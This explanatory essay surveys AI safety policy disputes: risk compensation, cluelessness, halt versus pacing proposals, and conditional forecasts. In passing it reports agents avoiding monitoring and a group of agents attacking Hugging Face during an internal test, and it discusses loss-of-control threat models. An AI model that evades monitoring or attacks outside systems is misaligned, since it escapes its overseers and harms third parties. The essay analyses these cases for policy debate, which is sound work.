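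In Trammell's model, outsiders do an amount *S* of safety research, and a developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so the developer's expected payoff is

(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*),

where *k* is how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. If *S* is below *k*, the developer deploys nothing. Above that, its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, so each extra unit of safety research leads it to deploy one more unit of capability. The table sets *k* at 1, an invented value, and adds a version in which the developer has no use for more than 3 units of capability.

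| Safety research | Capability deployed | Risk of catastrophe | Capability deployed, maximum 3 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 9 | 59% | 3 | 26% |
| 30 | 29 | 62% | 3 | 10% |

Doubling safety research from 2 to 4 raises the risk from 39% to 53%, because the developer responds by deploying a stronger system. If it kept capability at 1, the risk would fall to 22%. If there is a level of capability beyond which the developer gains nothing, the risk eventually falls as safety research increases.

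In aviation, early safety improvements allowed more crashes by making regular flights worthwhile. Almost nobody would fly if aircraft crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes. Later improvements made flying much safer, since pilots gain little from flying recklessly. AI may not reach a similar turning point for a long time, because more capable systems can keep bringing large rewards.

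Risk compensation also requires that fear of accidents is holding developers back. Trammell guessed that it wasn't holding them back much at the time, so he expected weak compensation then and possibly strong compensation later. Safety concerns were already limiting some uses of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* says that agencies and insurers mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods for consequential predictions, partly because complex models are harder to test for safety. Better safety methods could lead them to use more complex models.

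Frontier developers moved closer to the same position in 2026, when OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release over safety concerns. It restarted training after improving its safeguards, so the improvements also allowed it to build more capable models. Trammell describes this behaviour, but there is no evidence on whether the extra capability added more danger than the safeguards removed.

A developer may also accept more risk than society should. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that safety research could bring a system's risk just below the most the developer will accept, while deployment is still a terrible bet for everyone else. Bostrom's calculation, which counts only people alive now, favors launching once the risk is down to 19%, if it is falling by 10% a year. He leaves future generations for later work, but adding them to his formula with the invented figure used earlier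 lowers that threshold to about 1%. Suppose research cuts the risk from 25% to 15%, and a developer with the 19% threshold launches. If the system would otherwise never have been launched, the research added a 15% risk. If other researchers would have brought the risk down to 19% a few years later, the research made the launch happen earlier, but at a risk of 15% instead of 19%.

### Whether anyone can know the overall sign

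Interventions can backfire in so many ways that some people doubt anyone can tell whether one helps on balance. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky as saying that most work that touches policy has a high chance of being negative. Even technical research influences policy, because it affects how solvable the problem looks.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about consequences. Helping a stranger across a road might change which people meet and which children are born, but there is no reason to expect this to make the future better rather than worse. Greaves thinks people can set such "simple" cases aside. In "complex" cases, there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no obvious way to weigh them. RLHF is a complex case because it may have both helped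 safety researchers and sped up the development of the systems they fear. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the two kinds can't be separated and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* extends the problem to every choice that people make for impartial reasons. In outline, his argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person must have reason to expect that its total consequences are better, including those in the distant future.
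2. People are unaware of many possible consequences, or understand them only vaguely. Any exact estimate of the total would be arbitrary, so an honest estimate is a range.
3. For real choices, the ranges are too wide to show which action is better, whether people use formal models or rules of thumb.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. People can still have other reasons to act, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters. In the compute cap example, which uses invented numbers, the cap lowered the expected risk by 1.5 percentage points if adoption caused 1 point of harm, and raised it by 0.3 points if adoption caused 7. Someone whose estimate of that harm is too imprecise to justify any particular figure between 1 and 7 can't say whether the cap raises or lowers the risk.

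The first premise sets a much higher standard than most policy decisions require. A legislator who wants to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years doesn't have to estimate effects on the whole future. The shorter period makes the question easier, but the answer is still uncertain because overhang, displacement and backlash could all occur within it.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's post rejects the second premise and holds that people should always assign exact probabilities, which would give every action a definite expected value, however uncertain. DiGiovanni sees no reason to expect unknown benefits and harms to cancel out exactly, since each newly discovered consequence should change what people expect of the rest. The commenter answers that such discoveries are evidence about the direction of the error, and people should adjust their estimates accordingly. That works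 if the discoveries mostly point in the same direction, but on AI policy they often point in different ones.

The third premise is least convincing for interventions with short causal chains. When OpenAI closed the gap that had let agents avoid monitoring, the direct benefit was clear and the possible harms, such as overconfidence, were indirect. A five-year global pause could do good or harm through many more routes, most of which nobody has observed. The pause therefore has a much wider range of plausible effects, but nobody has shown exactly how wide a range must be before a best guess becomes worthless.

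Carlsmith is more confident about gaining the ability to slow AI development, which he calls "building the brakes", than about slowing down now. A chip registry and trained inspectors, for example, would not by themselves create a stock of unused chips or give a rival extra time. Governments could decide whether to slow down later, with better evidence.

Suppose that slowing down would lower the risk by 5 points in half of the possible situations and raise it by 4 points in the other half. A commitment to slow down in every situation lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average. If officials instead wait to see the situation before deciding whether to slow down, and decide correctly 70% of the time, the average reduction is 1.15 points. Waiting is better than the commitment if they are right more than about 56% of the time. If they are right less than about 44% of the time, their decisions raise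 the risk on average, and it would be better if they had no ability to slow down.

The power to slow or stop AI development could lead to risk compensation even if it is never used, because governments might let developers get closer to dangerous capabilities if they believe they can stop development in time. A law that specified in advance which test results or incidents would trigger a slowdown would give governments less room to do this, provided that the tests could detect the danger.

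## Why researchers reach opposite conclusions

In late November 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Both think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and both want mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. They disagree about how much time safety research needs and whether the United States can provide that time alone.

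In many disputes over AI policy, people accept most of the steps by which an intervention would lower risk, doubt one, and choose a policy that relies on the others.

### Halting until researchers understand more

MIRI, the research institute behind the treaty proposal described earlier, doubts that rushed safety research will protect anyone. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain MIRI's position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They consider loss of control the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, because developers barely understand how their systems work, have no robust way to control them, and could need decades to learn enough. (Peter Barnett of MIRI is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

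Barnett and Scher compare four paths and prefer the one in which governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would later use it for a global halt, until researchers had good reason to think that progress could resume without a catastrophe.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
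|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement. They list the difficulty of carrying out a halt separately, so the low ratings seem to apply to a halt that governments have already achieved.

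Supporters reply that political will can change. Carlsmith reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. But the Axis powers had already attacked, so the war is better evidence of how much governments can do about a danger they recognise than of what they would do about one that many of them doubt.

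Yudkowsky and Soares would use a halt to enhance human intelligence, because they think today's researchers are not clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, and the enhanced researchers would still be few and slow compared with AI. Copying human brains into software could avoid that limit, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that the purpose of a longer shutdown would be enhancement, a project member replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, would take at least thirty or forty years. A halt for this purpose would therefore have to survive many changes of government and remain effective despite decades of improvement in algorithms.

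### Slowing down and using the time

Amodei thinks a much shorter delay now, of a year or two, could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models make safety research far more productive than it used to be. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to studying human psychology in bacteria. Amodei also fears that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

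The Anthropic co-founder's main doubt about a pause is that China could overtake the United States and its allies. He insists that a slowdown must not let this happen, and he wants tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Lifland does not believe that researchers will know how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He thinks a pause now would show China that the United States was serious. If China refused an agreement, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

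The AI Futures Project is closer to MIRI than the word "pacing" suggests. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, say Plan A aims for roughly a decade of slower, transparent development. A member of the project wrote in the comments that Plan S, a longer shutdown, might be better than Plan A.

Amodei and Lifland may also differ about how safe AI must be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk starts at 40% and each year of research halves it. Someone who would accept a 10% risk would want a two-year delay, while someone who wanted it below 1% would need more than five years. Two people could therefore agree on how productive safety research is and still want very different delays.

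Amodei's main speed limit may also gain less time than he wants. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. In Lifland's projections, applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Even the longest delay is less than half the year Amodei hopes to use, although he would let an agency extend the wait and would add other limits. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days.

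Critics also question Amodei's confidence that careful companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Anthropic could build AI safely or how it would notice if it couldn't.

Some opponents of pacing may object to a policy that few supporters of pacing want. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many people who signed the July open letter don't want a pause, only the option to slow down later. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pacing to not fitting a car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. If thezvi is right, the two groups disagree mainly about whether automated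 research is about to speed up progress greatly.

### Restraint and technical work together

Carlsmith doubts that restraint can last for decades. Governments change, and inspectors can't easily verify that a rival has stopped looking for better algorithms. But he thinks a large group of countries could use controls on compute to prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and he expects the first years to be the most valuable for safety research.

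This is why he argues for technical work. If restraint will probably end, someone must learn how to make AI safe before it does. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so AI systems will have to do much of the work, and the rules must allow enough compute and sufficiently capable models for it. A ban on everything would give more time for this work but remove the best means of doing it.

Carlsmith also rejects relying on technical work alone. He says that if humanity can survive only by slowing down, opponents of restraint are in effect planning to die. Someone certain that only a ban of several decades could work would see little value in his combination of technical work and restraint, but he sees no good reason for such certainty.

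The dispute over RLHF applies to his combination too, since it works only if the research adds more protection than danger.

### Acting outside the laboratory, or acting later

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can restrict AI development without doing harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which spread gradually as organisations learned to use them. They argue that people can control AI best where they use it. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a sender who is advertising a product from one who is stealing passwords, so email filters offer better protection than safeguards in the model.

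Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions on who may build powerful models would become harder to enforce as costs fell, and would leave a few companies in control, so that a single failure could affect everyone. They therefore favour resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm, for example through stronger cyber defences and incident reporting.

The Hugging Face breach is some evidence against this view, because the agents attacked an outside company during an internal test, before any customer had used them. But it also partly supports the view, because the damage was small and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own.

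The Institute for Progress thinks AI development may eventually need limits, but doesn't need them yet. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but weaker evidence that this will make progress much faster or more dangerous. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began growing faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The Institute wants experts to decide now which kinds of automated research would be too risky. Under its proposal, if companies crossed that threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and staff to safety research, defences and serving customers.

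One advantage of thresholds is that people with different forecasts can agree on them. Someone who expects no acceleration gives up little by accepting a limit that applies only if acceleration happens. Setting limits in advance might also prevent panic after a disaster, when politicians could turn to cruder measures such as a ban on new data centres.

However, crossing a threshold might not change much. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that it would trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and that they are not certain pacing would do more good than harm. The plan also assumes that officials will have time to react, but the Institute itself asks how long they would have if capabilities kept growing exponentially. Many of the tools are also missing, since by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on ways to verify how AI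 chips are used.

### Which link each view doubts

Others doubt the case for intervening at all. The founders of Mechanize think economic incentives determine the course of technology, so an intervention can at most delay it. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks nobody can tell whether an intervention's effects will be good or bad overall.

Few of these writers say what would change their minds, so most of the last column below is an inference from their arguments.

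| View | Link doubted | Link relied on | Preferred intervention | Observation that would change the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Fast safety research gives enough protection | Governments can adopt and maintain a global ban | An off switch, then a long halt | Safety methods that keep working on much stronger models |
| Domestic pacing | Rivals would also stop | A year or two of extra research is enough | Waiting periods, evaluators and chip controls | Evidence that careful companies can't build AI safely |
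| Pacing by treaty | One country's lead provides enough time | The United States and China can verify an agreement | A pause, then a decade of slow development | High confidence in a safety method, or a firm Chinese refusal |
| Restraint with technical work | Restraint can last for decades | A few years of research, much of it by AI | Limits on compute, with safety research continuing | Automated safety research that repeatedly misleads its users |
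| Resilience | Governments can restrict development without harm | People can control AI where they use it | Better defences and incident reporting | Severe harm from an unreleased system that defences couldn't stop |
| Thresholds | Slowing down now is worth the cost | Officials will recognise danger and act in time | Preparation now, limits later | Progress too fast for officials to respond |
| Fixed course | People can change which technologies arrive | Competition keeps rewarding whoever builds | None, or faster development | A long, deliberate delay to a technology that promised quick profits |
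| Unknown sign | Anyone can judge the total effect | Reasons to act that don't depend on total effects | None on impartial grounds | A non-arbitrary way to weigh unforeseen effects |

### The opening sum with other inputs

The invented compute cap at the start had a net gain of 0.3 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 20 − 1), or 1.5 percentage points. The next table changes one input at a time and gives the value at which the gain becomes a loss. These inputs are also invented and don't come from the people described above.

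| Input | Original value | The cap does harm if the value is | View that doubts this link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption | 30% | never | Sceptics about political will |
| Chance of compliance | 60% | below 10% | Sceptics about promises and treaties |
| Share of the slowdown that survives | 50% | below 8.3% | Fixed course |
| Benefit of a full slowdown | 20 points | below 3.3 points | Halt |
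| Harm from adoption | 1 point | above 6 points | Resilience |

The conclusion is easiest to reverse by changing the estimate of harm. Reversing it through compliance, the surviving slowdown or the benefit would mean cutting that estimate to about a sixth of its original value, which few people would accept without strong evidence. The harm would have to rise sixfold, but that is only from 1 point to 6, and hardly anyone has measured it.

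The chance of adoption can still decide which of two policies deserves support. Suppose that governments adopt a global halt with a probability of only 5%, and that 80% compliance, 90% of the slowdown, a benefit of 50 points and 6 points of harm would follow. The gain is

0.05 × (0.8 × 0.9 × 50 − 6) = 1.5 percentage points,

the same as for the cap. If the chance of adoption is 10%, the halt is worth twice as much as the cap, and at 2% it is worth less than half as much. A campaign that raises the chance of adoption by one percentage point gains 0.3 points for the halt and 0.05 for the cap. People who think a campaign can change political will therefore have a reason to prefer the less likely policy.

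The calculation assumes that a halt removes 50 percentage points of risk, so the initial risk must be at least 50%. If the initial risk is 20%, the halt can remove at most 20 points, and its gain is at most 0.42.

### What forecasters expect policies to do

Published forecasts rarely estimate how much a specific policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The 272 experts in the survey described earlier answered questions about risks given unspecified "pragmatic" efforts, and Lifland's projections are about delay.

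The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, gives an unusually full set of conditional guesses in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. Because they are one person's guesses, they don't show how much estimates vary between people. The "point of no return" is the moment after which humans could no longer stop an AI whose goal was to eliminate them.

| Question | Alexander's estimate |
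|---|---|
| Would talks produce a well-designed pause if the United States approached China today? | 15% |
| Will the two countries agree to such a pause before the point of no return? | 40% |
| Will the first AIs past that point want to eliminate humanity, given current safety efforts? | 20% |
| The same, if companies made only the safety efforts that ordinary commercial incentives encourage? | 50% |
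| Would humanity destroy itself in some other way during a 30-year pause? | About 15% |

He also thinks that a strong safety team with plenty of compute and years to work would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one. That is a large effect for safety research, but it reflects both better staff and more time.

Alexander's estimate for a pause is harder to interpret. He puts the risk a few points above 20% without a pause, and a few points below 20% overall, given the 40% chance of a pause. If "a few" means two, the risk with a pause must be 12%, because 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 12 = 18. Some of that ten-point difference would exist even without the pause, because Alexander expects pauses to be more likely in situations where AI is easier to align anyway. He also suspects that a pause would mostly postpone the danger.

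### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Carlsmith is confident only of restraint lasting a few years, while Alexander thinks a good pause could last 20 to 50 years. They disagree about how quickly small groups could catch up by using better algorithms, and researchers can study this. How well safety methods transfer to stronger models and whether China would negotiate are also factual questions.

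Other disagreements would remain even if researchers had perfect information. For example, the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay depends on whose interests count. Carlsmith puts it at about 0.75 percentage points for people alive today, but only about 0.1 points for humanity's long-term future, his figure for the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If another year of research would lower the risk from AI by 0.5 points, someone who counts only people alive today should launch now, while someone who gives great weight to future generations should wait.

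A factual dispute can have nearly the same effect. Alexander's 15% over thirty years is about 0.5% a year, five times Carlsmith's figure for other catastrophes. At Alexander's rate, even someone who cares mainly about future generations would be close to indifferent about waiting.

Disputes about concentrated power involve both a question of fact, whether a treaty would give a few officials more control than a race would give a few companies, and a question of value, how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with extinction. If a policy lowered the chance of extinction by 5 percentage points and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by 8, only someone who considered dictatorship less than five eighths as bad as extinction would favor it. Alexander expects a dictator with unlimited wealth to have little reason for cruelty, so he would probably accept that tradeoff more readily than Amodei,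 who says authoritarian states must not build AI first.

People also want different things from a delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A is meant to reduce mass job loss and concentrated power as well as loss of control. Someone who cares about all three can support a slowdown that would do little for alignment.

Alexander has asked AI leaders whether they would want an indefinite pause if it bound every developer in the world, and thezvi wants Amodei to answer. The question helps to separate facts from values. If Amodei said yes, his objection would depend on whether China could be held to an agreement, and evidence about verification might change his mind. If he said no, his objection would depend more on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely. Carlsmith comes close to answering the question. He would expect a wise world with perfect coordination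 to hold back for several years, but he thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake.
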